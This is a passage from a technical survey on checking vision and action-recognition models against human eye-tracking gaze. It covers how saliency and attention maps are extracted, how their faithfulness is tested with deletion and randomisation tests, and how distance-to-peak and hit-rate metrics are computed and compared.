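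Published blur widths are hard to compare because the number reported may be either the Gaussian's standard deviation or the full width of the window that holds it. Mathe and Sminchisescu match the blur to a span of 1.5 degrees. Lai and colleagues use a kernel size of 19, which normally means the window's full width, so the standard deviation must be a good deal smaller.

### When it is safe to keep every gaze point

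Some researchers don't separate fixations from saccades. In *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents*, Karim, Li and Qin (2020) trained a network to predict from dashboard-camera video whether an accident was about to happen, and used Grad-CAM to map the regions behind its predictions. They then showed 100 five-second clips, half with an accident, to 12 volunteers who imagined they were driving. An eye tracker recorded about 720,000 gaze points, or 144 per frame, and the researchers blurred all of them into gaze maps with a 30-by-30-pixel filter.

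They scored each of the network's maps by how many standard deviations the values where people looked were above the map's average. The score was 1.23 for clips with an accident and 0.50 for clips without one, so agreement was better when there was something specific to look at. In normal traffic, viewers still have to look somewhere, such as the road or a traffic light, but a map of evidence for an accident has nothing in particular to mark. We therefore can't conclude much about the network from low agreement on those clips.

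Keeping all the gaze points did little harm in this study, because 93% of them belonged to fixations. About ten of the 144 points in a typical frame fell outside fixations, and ten scattered points barely change a map. Keeping every point also gives longer fixations more weight, since they contribute more samples.

Using gaze points without filtering for fixations would be a bad idea for EGTEA. Only 53.6% of its gaze points are known fixations, and each frame has one observer, so a point recorded during a saccade would be the only reference for that frame.

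### Substitutes for recorded gaze

Someone without an eye tracker can record viewers' mouse movements instead. In one common design, the picture is blurry except for a small window around the cursor, which viewers move to see what they want. John and colleagues mention SALICON, a dataset of still images for which online volunteers supplied mouse movements in place of gaze. This method is cheap and can reach many people. But a hand moves more slowly than an eye, so in a video, an action such as a knife cut may be over before the cursor reaches it.

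Clicks are slower still, though people can make them on a paused frame. The instruction determines what they measure. The clicks that Tavakoli and colleagues collected, for instance, were guesses about gaze. If people are told to click where the action happens, their clicks are a direct, if rough, annotation of what the check is meant to find rather than a substitute for gaze, and are probably better than gaze for that purpose.

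Gaze predicted by another network is the most tempting substitute for human gaze, because it needs no people and works on any video. In *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026) used the network of Lai and colleagues to predict gaze for all the Ego4D video that lacked it. They took the peak of each predicted map as the gaze point and cropped the image around it to train a vision model. A crop can tolerate a fairly large error because the object may still be inside it, but a distance to peak cannot tolerate an error that large.

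Predicted gaze has large errors. On EGTEA, *GazeFlow* misses the recorded gaze by an average of 9.01 degrees, the best result among the methods it compares. That is about 190 pixels, more than six times the error of a current wearable tracker. At 60 centimetres from the eyes, it is 9.5 centimetres, enough to confuse a tomato with the bowl beside it. Always guessing the centre of the image gives an error of 16.07 degrees, so the network has learned a good deal. The margin is much smaller on Ego4D, where the network of Lai and colleagues is off by 11.52 degrees, compared with 13.92 for guessing the centre.

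Better predictors would not solve the main problem, which is that predicted gaze comes from another vision model. Two networks trained on similar video can share biases. If both give too much weight to bright objects or the middle of the frame, their maps will agree whether or not the action is there.

*GazeFlow* shows how close gaze prediction and action recognition can be. A simple classifier trained on the frozen network's internal summary of each clip picked the right one of EGTEA's 106 actions 49.1% of the time, although the network itself was trained without action labels. A gaze predictor of this sort is already partly an action recogniser. If an action model agrees with it, the researcher learns that the two models use similar parts of the picture, but not whether a person would have looked there.

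## Extracting a map from the model

An action-recognition network outputs a score for each action, such as "cut tomato", but no heatmap. The map has to be calculated separately, and two methods can put its peak in different places for the same network and frame.

### Attention from the class token

The simplest map uses the attention weights of one head in a vision transformer. The head computes a "query" from the class token and a "key" from each patch and from the class token itself. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then rescales the scores to add up to one. In a frame of 224 by 224 pixels with patches 16 pixels wide, this gives 196 weights for the patches and one for the class token. The researcher drops the class token's weight and arranges the rest in a 14 by 14 grid.

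A patch's weight measures how much of its information the head mixes into the class token, but not whether later layers use that information. By the last layer, each patch's representation also contains information from other patches, so a high weight on the tomato may reflect information from the knife.

Many researchers average the last layer's heads into one map. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, averaged the maps of several public models over a large set of photographs. They found artefacts, patches with unusually strong signals, in the maps of DeiT III, CLIP and DINOv2. Maps from a version of DINOv2 with "registers", extra tokens that correspond to no patch, were cleaner. Artefacts are a serious problem for the distance to peak because a single one can become the peak. If it is in a corner of a 224-pixel frame and the cook is looking at the centre,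 the distance is about 147 pixels wherever else the network attends. A researcher can find artefacts by averaging maps over many unrelated clips and looking for isolated cells that stay high.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout traces information back through all the layers. For each layer, it averages the heads' attention weights into a table A, in which each row holds one token's weights for all the tokens. Because each token also carries its own information forward unchanged, rollout replaces A with ½A + ½I, where I is the table in which every token attends only to itself. It then multiplies the layers' tables together, and the class token's row of the product is the map.

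Suppose a network has two layers. In the first, the tomato patch attends only to the knife patch, while the knife patch and the class token each attend only to themselves. In the second, the class token attends only to the tomato patch. The last layer's attention map puts all the class token's weight on the tomato patch. Rollout gives a quarter of the weight to each of the two patches and leaves half on the class token.

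In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), rollout through 12 layers scored 0.211 (lower is better) on a small vision transformer. Using only the last layer's attention worsened the score by about 0.16. But rollout treats each layer as simple mixing, and Stefani and colleagues cite the criticism that it can't separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. It also produces the same map for every label.

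### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces a map for one chosen label, c. Let z be the network's score for that label before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Let A₁, A₂ and so on be the grids of features in a late layer, each with Z cells. The weight of grid k is the average effect of its cells on the score:

αₖ = (1/Z) × the sum over all cells (i, j) of ∂z/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The map is the weighted sum of the grids, with negative values set to zero:

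M(i, j) = max(0, α₁A₁(i, j) + α₂A₂(i, j) + …)

For example, suppose one grid responds to blades and has weight 2 for "cut tomato", and another responds to running water and has weight −1. A cell on the knife, with values of 3 for blade and 0 for water, gets 6. A cell on the tap, with values of 0.5 and 4, gets −3, which is set to zero, so the map is blank there even though the water lowered the score.

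Each grid has a single weight for all its cells, so an unused knife on the counter can appear as bright in the map as the one in the cook's hand. HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by multiplying each cell by its own gradient.

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks. To apply it to a transformer, researchers treat the patches in a late layer as the feature grid. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Stefani and colleagues consider Grad-CAM unsuitable for transformers, and it scored only 0.492 in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, against 0.211 for rollout on the same network. However, in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), it was among the best of seven methods tested on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. There is no general rule for which method suits a given network, so researchers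 need to test the methods on the network they are studying.

### Relevance propagation and occlusion

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the label's score and distributes it backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its share to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from a small correction that prevents division by zero, so each pixel ends up with part of the original score.

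For transformers, Stefani and colleagues use a version that resembles rollout. In each layer, it multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by the gradient of the label's score, removes negative values and averages over the heads. It then adds the identity matrix and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. Unlike rollout, it gives a different map for each label.

Occlusion measures the effect on the output directly:

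M(u) = z(frame) − z(frame with region u covered)

Occlusion can miss evidence when either of two clues is enough. If the network can recognize "cut tomato" from either the knife or the tomato, covering one of them hardly changes the score, so both look unimportant. Occlusion also takes a lot of computation. With 196 patches, each frame takes 197 runs, one for each covered patch and one with nothing covered, so a sample of 4,560 frames would take about 900,000 runs. But occlusion needs only the network's input and output, so it works on commercial models whose internals are closed.

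### Maps for video

Many video transformers cut a clip into blocks that span multiple frames. If each block covers 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, a 16-frame clip at 224 by 224 pixels gives 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 blocks. The class token's attention is spread over all of them, and some moments get much more than others. A pair of frames that receives 1% of the total still has a peak, but that peak is very weak evidence about the label. The researcher should therefore report each pair's share of the total and check whether the average distance to peak changes when it is weighted by these shares.

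Some networks process each frame separately and then combine the results. Poolpol and colleagues used a similar network for MRI, which processes each slice of a scan separately before a second transformer combines the slices. They multiplied each slice's attention map by the weight the second transformer gave that slice, and the same calculation works for frames. If a network attends over space and time in separate steps, rollout has to include the attention tables for both.

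Grad-CAM extends to video by averaging the gradients over time as well as space. If a late layer has reduced 16 frames to two time steps, each map covers eight frames, or a third of a second at 24 frames a second. A viewer's eyes can move to another object in that time. Relevance propagation preserves total relevance over the whole clip, so adding up the values in one frame gives that frame's contribution.

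Occlusion needs more care because if the researcher covers the tomato in only one frame, the network can still use it in the next. The cover has to stay on the object for the whole clip, which in egocentric video means tracking the object as the camera moves.

### Choices that fix the answer in advance

The grid limits how small the distance to peak can be. In the 448-pixel images that Stefani and colleagues used, the 14 by 14 Grad-CAM grid has cells 32 pixels wide, while their transformer map has 28 by 28 cells, each 16 pixels wide. If both networks always mark the cell containing the gaze point, and gaze points fall evenly within cells, the average distance from the gaze point to the cell's centre is 12.2 pixels on the coarse grid and 6.1 on the fine one, so the transformer appears twice as accurate. If an EGTEA frame were shrunk to this height, the 1.41-degree tracking error would be about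 14 pixels, so the coarse grid alone adds almost as much error as the tracker. Averaging the finer map down to 14 by 14 before finding the peak makes the comparison fair.

The choice of head matters even more. Among the 72 heads of the transformers that Yamamoto and colleagues examined, at least one will often match gaze by chance. If each head's peak had an independent 5% chance of landing near the gaze point, at least one would do so in 97.5% of frames. A researcher who wants to use the best head must choose it on one set of clips and report its distance from the gaze point on another.

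Some heads also agree with gaze because they attend mostly to the middle of the image. Nozawa and colleagues found that the average maps of most heads in the last layer of DINOv2 were concentrated around the centre. This may be partly because the photographs tend to have their subject in the middle. Such a head would still score well on a cooking video in which the cook mostly looks straight ahead.

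For methods that depend on the label, the researcher also has to choose which label to use. If the network labels a "cut tomato" clip as "wash tomato", its map for "wash tomato" may peak on the tap while its map for "cut tomato" peaks on the knife. The predicted label is the right choice for finding out what the network used. The map for the correct label would show where there was some evidence for an answer the network didn't give. It helps to report correctly and incorrectly labelled clips separately.

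Even switching from Grad-CAM to a closely related method can change the result. For one network on chest X-rays, Stefani and colleagues found that the map's correlation with gaze was 0.15 using Grad-CAM and 0.35 using Score-CAM, which weights each feature grid by testing its effect on the output.

### The dispute over attention, and the randomisation tests

The fourth assumption of a gaze check is that the model map shows what the model relies on. Language model researchers argued about this in 2019. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported that attention weights in text classifiers often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance. They also found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and concluded that attention is not explanation. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that this depends on what counts as an explanation. They also objected that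 Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for each text separately, which is much easier than training a working model that produces such weights.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had raised a similar challenge to saliency maps a year earlier, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. A map that shows what the network learned should change as this happens. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive signals backwards, and from its combination with Grad-CAM stayed the same. The same two methods also failed a second test, which compared maps from normally trained networks with maps from networks that had memorised more than 95% of their shuffled training labels.

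The maps that failed resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without any training. Such a map could still pass a gaze check, because people often look at objects with clear outlines. In a kitchen scene, it could peak on the knife, close to the cook's gaze, and have nothing to do with the network's decision.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the weight test's result depends on the images. It combined several objects in each picture and trained networks to label only one of them, so the correct location was known. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these pictures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the layer-by-layer test to a vision transformer and found little similarity between the maps before and after. This suggests that the maps depend on the learned weights. The paper also takes it as a sign that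 the maps show what the model sees, but a map can depend on the weights and still peak in a place that doesn't affect the output.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test checks the map against the network's output. The researcher removes patches from the image, from the highest map value to the lowest, and records the network's confidence in the label after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence falls quickly. The usual score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of the image removed, so a smaller area is better. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so a larger area is better.

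Poolpol and colleagues ran both tests on 116 breast scans, removing 5% of the patches at a time. They also removed patches at random as a control, and tried several ways of removing them. Attention masking makes the transformer ignore a patch entirely, whereas the other ways paint over it. These are some of the deletion scores:

| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
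| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.346 | 0.336 |

With black patches, even the best methods look hardly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues think black patches disrupt the network wherever they are because they are so unlike anything in the training scans. Attention masking shows clear differences between the methods.

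With attention masking, last-layer attention scored 0.407 and plain rollout 0.413, both well below the random order's 0.512 (lower is better). Attention carried some information about what mattered to this network, but less than the best label-specific maps. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all labels, its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, so much of its advantage came from targeting a specific label. The network was right only 57% of the time, and the methods may rank differently on more accurate networks.

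*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) also found rollout weaker than methods that use the label. It removed 196 patches one by one, first from most to least important and then in reverse, and scored each method by the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves, where higher is better. On ImageNet photographs, rollout scored 0.27 and relevance propagation 0.34. The gap was much larger on a two-class set of everyday scenes, where rollout scored 0.15 and relevance propagation 0.40. If an image contains both a cat and a sofa, a map that ignores the label can't separate the evidence for each, and the same problem arises in a kitchen full of objects.

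A map that marks the expected place more tightly can be less faithful to the model. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM on a network that recognises hand signs. Grad-CAM++ marked the fingers tightly, while Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and some of the surroundings. Over 200 images, Grad-CAM had better deletion (0.081 against 0.110) and insertion (0.888 against 0.774) scores. When the network received only the region marked by Grad-CAM++, its confidence fell by an average of 97%, so it had been using the rest of the hand. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) found that Grad-CAM matched the outlined wound better in images of foot ulcers, but rollout was slightly more faithful. A researcher who picks the map closest to gaze may therefore pick a less faithful one.

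### Changing attention to see whether the output changes

Researchers can also alter the attention weights. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) did this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text and answers in text. "Gaze" here means the model's attention, and the study did not record human eye movements.

They showed the model six-panel comic strips and asked about each panel in turn. For each of the 1,152 attention heads in the language part of the model, they measured how much attention went to the panel being asked about. They took the 100 heads with the highest average and forced them to attend to one chosen panel. On 500 new strips, another AI model judged that the answer described the chosen panel 83.1% of the time. Guessing would give 16.7%, and forcing 100 other heads gave 14.6%. Forcing all the heads mostly produced nonsense.

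Forcing the heads to attend to one object in a photograph led the model to name that object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for other heads. This is good evidence that attention in certain heads affects the output. It doesn't show that an answer always depends on the place where these heads attend most, because forced attention is far more extreme than attention in normal use.

The choice of heads mattered. Gandikota and Bau also tried two earlier methods of finding heads that attend to images, and the three lists of 100 had only 13 heads in common. Forcing the heads from the other two lists worked 69.0% and 60.2% of the time. All three methods are sensible ways to define "the heads that look at the image", but each would give a different map for a gaze check.

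The effect was also much weaker in some models. It peaked at 39.0% in LLaVA-1.5, 35.3% in LLaVA-NeXT and 8.3% in Bunny-3B. The developers of these three models froze the vision encoder, the part that processes the image, while training the rest. Ovis1.5 has the same kind of encoder as Bunny-3B, but its developers trained the encoder further, and the effect reached 68.7%. Gandikota and Bau offer frozen encoders only as a hypothesis for the difference, because the models also differ in other ways.

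These results concern models that generate descriptions. An action recogniser with a class token may work differently, so researchers should test the heads in their own model before treating the heads' attention as evidence.

### Asking a model where it looks

With a model that answers in text, researchers can skip these calculations and ask it for the important regions. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, obtained maps this way from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They recorded the gaze of ten students who viewed 33 pictures of streets, corridors and other places for ten seconds each. The students expected to choose their favourite and least favourite pictures afterwards and were not told to look for danger.

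GPT-4o returned 20 to 25 points per picture, each with a weight. Wang and Vallejo drew a disc at each point and blurred the result into a heatmap. They gave three other models the same prompt:

| Model | Correlation with gaze map | Standard deviations above average where people looked | Divergence from gaze map (lower is better) | Chance of ranking a gazed place above another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
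| GPT-4o | 0.515 | 0.988 | 1.766 | 0.806 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.571 | 1.131 | 2.750 | 0.840 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.514 | 1.006 | 2.018 | 0.821 |
| Claude | 0.425 | 0.827 | 2.355 | 0.779 |

The scores show moderate agreement, but the model was prompted to predict where people would look, not to report where it looks itself. The prompt also gave priority to faces, vehicles, hazards and text, and added a mild preference for the centre. The study therefore tests gaze prediction, with part of the answer supplied in the prompt. Wang and Vallejo compare the last column only with 0.5, the score of a random map, but in the film clips that Mathe and Sminchisescu used, gaze from an unrelated video reached 0.72 on a similar score.

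Asking the model which region it used would not solve the problem. It would generate the coordinates as text, and nothing in that process has to measure which pixels affected its earlier output. It could name the knife because knives usually go with cutting, even if it had recognised the action from the sink. A researcher can test whether the model used the region it named by covering that region and asking for the action again.

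### The test to run before using gaze

The researcher should choose the method for extracting the map without looking at the gaze data, because otherwise it is easy to keep trying methods until one agrees with gaze. The researcher can instead choose using a deletion test on the clips set aside for this purpose.

1. Compute each candidate map for the predicted label, and reduce all the maps to the same grid.

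2. Remove 5% of the cells at a time, highest values first, and record the network's confidence in that label. In a video, remove the cells belonging to each frame's map, so that a covered object stays covered as it moves.

3. Use attention masking if the network is a transformer. For a convolutional network, try at least two replacements, such as a blur and the average colour, and distrust a ranking that changes between them.

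4. Repeat the removal in random order, and once more from the centre outwards. A map that does no better than the centre order may only reflect the fact that objects tend to be in the middle.

5. Test the peak separately, because the distance to peak ignores the rest of the map. Cover the peak and its eight neighbours, then cover blocks of the same size elsewhere in the frame. The fall in confidence should usually be larger at the peak.

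6. Calculate the differences clip by clip, not frame by frame.

Occlusion maps have an advantage in this test because both the maps and the test rely on covering parts of the input and measuring the effect. If an occlusion map wins narrowly, an insertion test is a useful second check, although it isn't fully independent either.

If no map beats the random order, the distance to peak, whether large or small, is not evidence of whether the network used the right place. If a map beats the random order but fails the peak test, the researcher can still compare the whole map with gaze, but should not report the distance to its peak as evidence about the model.

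## Measuring the distance from gaze to the map's peak

With gaze points and a model map for each frame, the comparison takes very little calculation. For frame t, the researcher finds the peak pₜ, which is the position u where the model map Mₜ has its highest value:

pₜ = argmax Mₜ(u)

The distance to peak is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between pₜ and the gaze point gₜ:

dₜ = √((horizontal difference)² + (vertical difference)²)

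The score for the model is the average of dₜ over all frames with valid gaze, and a lower score means closer agreement.

The result depends on how the researcher averages the distances. Suppose one clip has 180 frames with an average distance of 40 pixels, and another has 20 frames with an average of 200. The average over all 200 frames is 56 pixels, but the average of the two clip averages is 120. *GazeFlow* averages within each clip first and then over clips, so every clip counts equally regardless of length. This is a sensible default for a gaze check, because a few long clips of stirring could otherwise dominate the average.

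### One distance in three units

Here is an example with invented numbers. A frame is 640 pixels wide and 480 high. The network squeezes it into a square and divides it into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, so each patch covers about 45.7 by 34.3 pixels of the original frame. The cook is looking at the point (400, 300), measured from the top left corner. The model's map peaks in the patch at column 11, row 11, whose centre is at (480, 360).

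**Pixels.** The two points are 80 pixels apart horizontally and 60 vertically, so the distance is √(80² + 60²) = 100 pixels.

Expressing the distance as a share of the frame's diagonal allows comparisons between videos of different sizes. In a 640 × 480 frame, the diagonal is √(640² + 480²) = 800 pixels, so a distance of 100 pixels is 12.5% of it.

**Degrees.** Each pixel corresponds to a ray from the camera into the scene, and the distance is the angle between two rays. In the simplest model of a camera, the pinhole model, the ray through pixel (x, y) has the direction (x − 320, y − 240, f). The first two numbers measure the pixel's offset from the centre of the frame, and f is the focal length in pixels. For a camera that covers 60 degrees across 640 pixels,

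f = 320 / tan(30°) ≈ 554

The ray to the gaze point is then a = (80, 60, 554) and the ray to the peak is b = (160, 120, 554). The angle θ between them follows from

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|) ≈ 0.986

which gives θ ≈ 9.6 degrees.

Researchers who test eye trackers measure error the same way. *3D Gaze Estimation from 2D Pupil Positions on Monocular Head-Mounted Eye Trackers* (2016) measures the angle between two lines from the scene camera, one through the estimated gaze position and one to the true target. The survey *Automatic Gaze Analysis* (2021) lists this angle and the distance between the estimated position and the target as the usual measures of error.

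The three units can rank models differently. A distance of 100 pixels is 10.2 degrees if it runs outwards from the centre of the frame but only 7.4 degrees if it ends in a corner, so a miss near the edge counts for less in degrees than in pixels. Wide-angle cameras bend straight lines, so the researcher has to correct for the lens before using the pinhole formula. For people watching a monitor, f is the distance from the eye to the screen, converted to pixels. At 60 centimetres from a typical 24-inch monitor, f is about 2,160 pixels, and 100 pixels on the screen is 2.6 degrees.

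The researcher should measure the distance in the original frame, not in the resized square that the network received. In a 224-by-224-pixel square, a horizontal miss of 100 original pixels shrinks to 35 pixels and a vertical miss of the same size to 47. Vertical misses would then count a third more than horizontal ones just because of the resizing.

### What rounding to a patch costs

The grid in the example has no positions between patch centres. If the cook looks at the corner of a patch and the map peaks in that same patch, the distance is

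√(22.9² + 17.1²) ≈ 28.6 pixels

even though the map could not have come any closer. If gaze points fall evenly within the patches, the average cost is 15.4 pixels. In the example, a perfect map would have scored 14.3 pixels, the distance from the gaze point to the centre of its own patch.

Smoothly enlarging the map can place the peak between patch centres, but it adds no information about where the network attended. Researchers should report the rounding error next to the result, so that readers don't take a ten-pixel difference between two models too seriously.

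### Counting hits within a radius

The hit rate is the share of frames in which the distance to peak is at most a chosen radius r. The example frame is a miss at a radius of 50 pixels and only just a hit at 100.

The radius should be larger than the combined measurement error. The tracker error of 1.41 degrees (about 15 pixels in this frame) and a rounding error of up to 28.6 pixels add up to about 44 pixels, so with a smaller radius, a peak in the correct patch could count as a miss. The radius should also be smaller than the distance between neighbouring objects, or a peak on the bowl will count as a hit on the tomato. At this frame size, 50 pixels is a reasonable compromise for objects about ten centimetres apart and 60 centimetres from the eyes.

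Reporting several radii is better than reporting one, because a researcher could choose a single radius that makes the model look good. *Gaze Estimation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), which estimates where on a table a person is looking, gives the share of estimates within 10, 20 and 50 centimetres. Larger radii produce more hits by chance, since a circle with a 50-pixel radius covers 2.6% of the frame and one with a 100-pixel radius covers 10.2%.

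A box around an object can replace the circle. In 227 frames, Huang and colleagues drew a box around the object the camera wearer would look at next. The peak of their network's prediction fell inside the box in 86.8% of frames, compared with 10.7% for random positions.

### The same measure in gaze prediction

Researchers who train networks to predict gaze call this distance average angular error when it is measured in degrees. They usually take the peak of the network's predicted gaze map as the predicted gaze point and measure its angle from the recorded one. A gaze check uses the same calculation, but the distance isn't necessarily a fault in an action recogniser, because its task is not to predict gaze.

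Published errors from gaze prediction give a rough sense of scale. *GazeFlow*, a network trained to predict gaze, is off by about 9 degrees on EGTEA and 10.46 degrees on Ego4D. An action recogniser whose peaks were that far from gaze would be about as close as *GazeFlow*.

Angular errors from different papers are often not comparable. Huang and colleagues reported an error of 4.0 degrees for their network on GTEA Gaze Plus, the older dataset that EGTEA contains. When *GazeFlow* retrained the same network on EGTEA, the error was 9.88 degrees. Even the error from always guessing the centre of the frame rose from 8.6 degrees in the older paper to 16.07 in the newer one. EGTEA has more people and more recordings, which may explain some of this increase. But the centre guess involves no training, and the difference is so large that the papers probably also select frames or convert pixels to degrees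 differently. Researchers should therefore calculate a gaze predictor's error with their own code, on their own frames, before comparing a model with it.

Pixel distances are no easier to compare. *EgoGazeLite* (Stoiber and Lassen, 2026) reports an average error of 8.33 degrees, or 26.35 pixels, for a small gaze predictor designed to run on a phone. The video is 1,404 pixels wide, but the 26.35 pixels presumably refer to the network's 300 by 300 output map. In the original video, the same distance would be about 123 pixels. The error also varies by activity, from 7.58 degrees for cooking to 10.23 for playing music.

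### What the measure does well

The distance to peak is easy to calculate and explain. A reader can picture 9.6 degrees as about ten centimetres on a chopping board 60 centimetres away, whereas a correlation of 0.4 between two heatmaps has no physical equivalent. The distance can also be calculated from a single gaze point per frame, without blurring.

The distance also doesn't depend on the scale of the map. Attention weights add up to one, while Grad-CAM values can be any size. Doubling or squaring all the values in a map leaves its peak in the same place, so researchers can compare maps from different methods directly. This holds only if the researcher smooths the map before rescaling it, because averaging squared values can move the peak.

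However, the measure ignores everything in the map except the position of its peak. *GazeFlow* compared its full network, which produces many possible gaze points per frame, with a version that produces only one. The angular error rose only slightly, from 8.81 to 9.12 degrees, but a score that uses the whole map fell from 0.970 to 0.903.

### Treating an attention head as a viewer

Yamamoto and colleagues based their whole study on the distance from human gaze to the map's peak. They treated the peak of each attention head's map as that head's gaze point and asked which heads' gaze points were close to where people looked in a video.

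They trained 36 vision transformers on 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The networks had 4, 8 or 12 layers, with six networks for each combination of depth and training method. Half learned from labels that sort the photographs into 1,000 categories, and half learned without labels, by a method called DINO. In DINO, a "student" network receives small and large crops of a photograph and learns to produce the same output as a "teacher" network, which receives only the large crops. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

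The human gaze recordings came from two existing datasets. In one, 104 adults and children, half of them autistic, watched a 77-second video made of 12 film and television clips, all featuring people. In the other, 63 adults each watched around 40 clips from a set of 200, with each clip lasting about 30 seconds. The set had 120 clips of drama and similar material, 40 of cartoons and 40 of nature films or documentaries.

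The networks received the videos one frame at a time. The researchers enlarged each head's attention map to the size of the frame, smoothed it by averaging over a square two patches wide, and took the peak as the head's gaze point. For every pair of viewers, human or head, they calculated the median distance between the two gaze points over the video.

This produces a large table of distances, which is hard to interpret directly. The researchers therefore used multidimensional scaling, a method that places points so that the distances between them match a table, like reconstructing a map from the distances between towns. They placed the people first and then added the heads. A head's score is its distance from the middle of the human group. They used two dimensions for pictures, which underestimated distances by up to 9%, and 32 for the scores, which reduced the underestimate to less than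 1%.

The 12-layer DINO networks came closest to people. The researchers took the five closest heads from each network and compared their scores with those of the non-autistic adults. The difference was not statistically significant for the 12-layer DINO networks (p = 0.10), but it was for every other group (p < 0.001), including the networks trained with labels at all three depths. An older gaze-predicting saliency model was further from the adults than any of the transformers in the two-dimensional plot. Three recent models trained on human gaze were close to the adults.

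The p-value of 0.10 is weak evidence that these heads attend to where people look. It was corrected for multiple tests by multiplying it by the number of tests. If the correction was for the nine groups compared with the adults, the uncorrected value was about 0.01. The safer conclusion is that the 12-layer DINO heads were much closer to people than the other transformers.

Agreement with gaze also depended on the layer. In the 12-layer DINO networks, the median score of the heads improved from the first layer to layers 8 and 9 and then worsened. A researcher who uses only the last layer, as is common, would miss the heads closest to gaze.

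The researchers then sorted 144 heads by the similarity of their attention maps. These were all the heads from layers 7 and 8 of the six 8-layer DINO networks and layers 9 and 10 of the six 12-layer ones. (The University of Osaka's *Self-trained vision transformers mimic human gaze with surprising precision* (2025), a press release, attributes all 144 to the 12-layer model.) The heads fell into three groups:

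| Number of heads | Share | Where the attention went | Distance from human gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 17% | Faces, mostly of the main character | Smallest |
| 92 | 64% | Whole bodies, with sharp outlines | Intermediate |
| 28 | 19% | Background | Largest |

In three clips with hand-marked faces, the peaks of the heads in the face group were on a face for a median of 92% of the time, compared with 65% for the gaze of non-autistic adults. The peaks were on the eyes about as often as the adults' gaze was (42% and 43%), but on the mouth far more often (32% and 12%).

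This preference limits what the result means for action recognition. The DINO heads matched human gaze less well on cartoons than on drama, and even less well on nature films, which had no human characters. A cooking video from a head camera shows hands and food but hardly any faces. Yamamoto and colleagues also trained none of their networks to recognise actions.

The networks also processed each frame separately, so they lacked information about movement. In a six-second clip of two boys talking, adults switched their gaze between the boys four times, at nearly the same moments, while the face heads stayed mostly on the boy on the right. A head can miss every such switch and still have a small average distance over the whole video.

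### Picking the closest head

Chance matches make the closest of many heads look better than it is. Suppose that each of 144 heads has a true average distance of 100 pixels, and that chance differences between clips make the measured averages vary with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The smallest measured average will typically be about 74 pixels, but the same head should average about 100 pixels on new clips.

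Yamamoto and colleagues picked each network's best heads using the same clips on which they compared those heads with people. A 12-layer network has 72 heads to pick from and a 4-layer network has 24, so deeper networks were more likely to have a close match by chance. This could explain part of the deeper networks' advantage, but not DINO's advantage over training with labels, since networks of the same depth have the same number of heads. Picking the best heads also doesn't affect the pattern across layers, which uses the median of all the heads in a layer.

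Heads that were close to gaze in one dataset tended to be close in the other. Across all heads, scores on the television and film video correlated strongly with scores on the drama clips (0.91 to 0.96, depending on the type of network), and a little less with scores on cartoons (0.88 to 0.95) and nature films (0.79 to 0.91). But a correlation across all heads can be high even if the ranking of the closest few changes, so it doesn't replace testing the chosen heads on new clips.

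In EGTEA, the researcher could pick the closest head on the videos of 16 of the 32 people, measure its distance to peak on the other 16, then swap the two halves and average the results. The split should be by person, not by clip, because clips from one session share the same tracker calibration and habits of looking.

Held-out clips show whether a head reliably follows gaze, but not whether the network uses that head. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, removing heads at random hurt performance more, on average, than removing the same number of heads that attended to the same symbols as people. The researcher should therefore remove the chosen head and check whether the network gets worse at recognising actions.

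### When the average hides the misses

Two models can have the same average distance and behave very differently. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances in 100 frames | 60 pixels in every frame | 20 pixels in 90 frames, 420 in the other 10 |
| Mean | 60 pixels | 60 pixels |
| Median | 60 pixels | 20 pixels |
| Hit rate within 50 pixels | 0% | 90% |
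| 95th percentile | 60 pixels | 420 pixels |

Model A's peak is always slightly off the gaze point, perhaps because the eye tracker has slipped or the map's grid is coarse. Model B's peak is on target in nine frames out of ten and on the other side of the picture in the rest. Those frames are the most worth examining, because they may show the model relying on the background.

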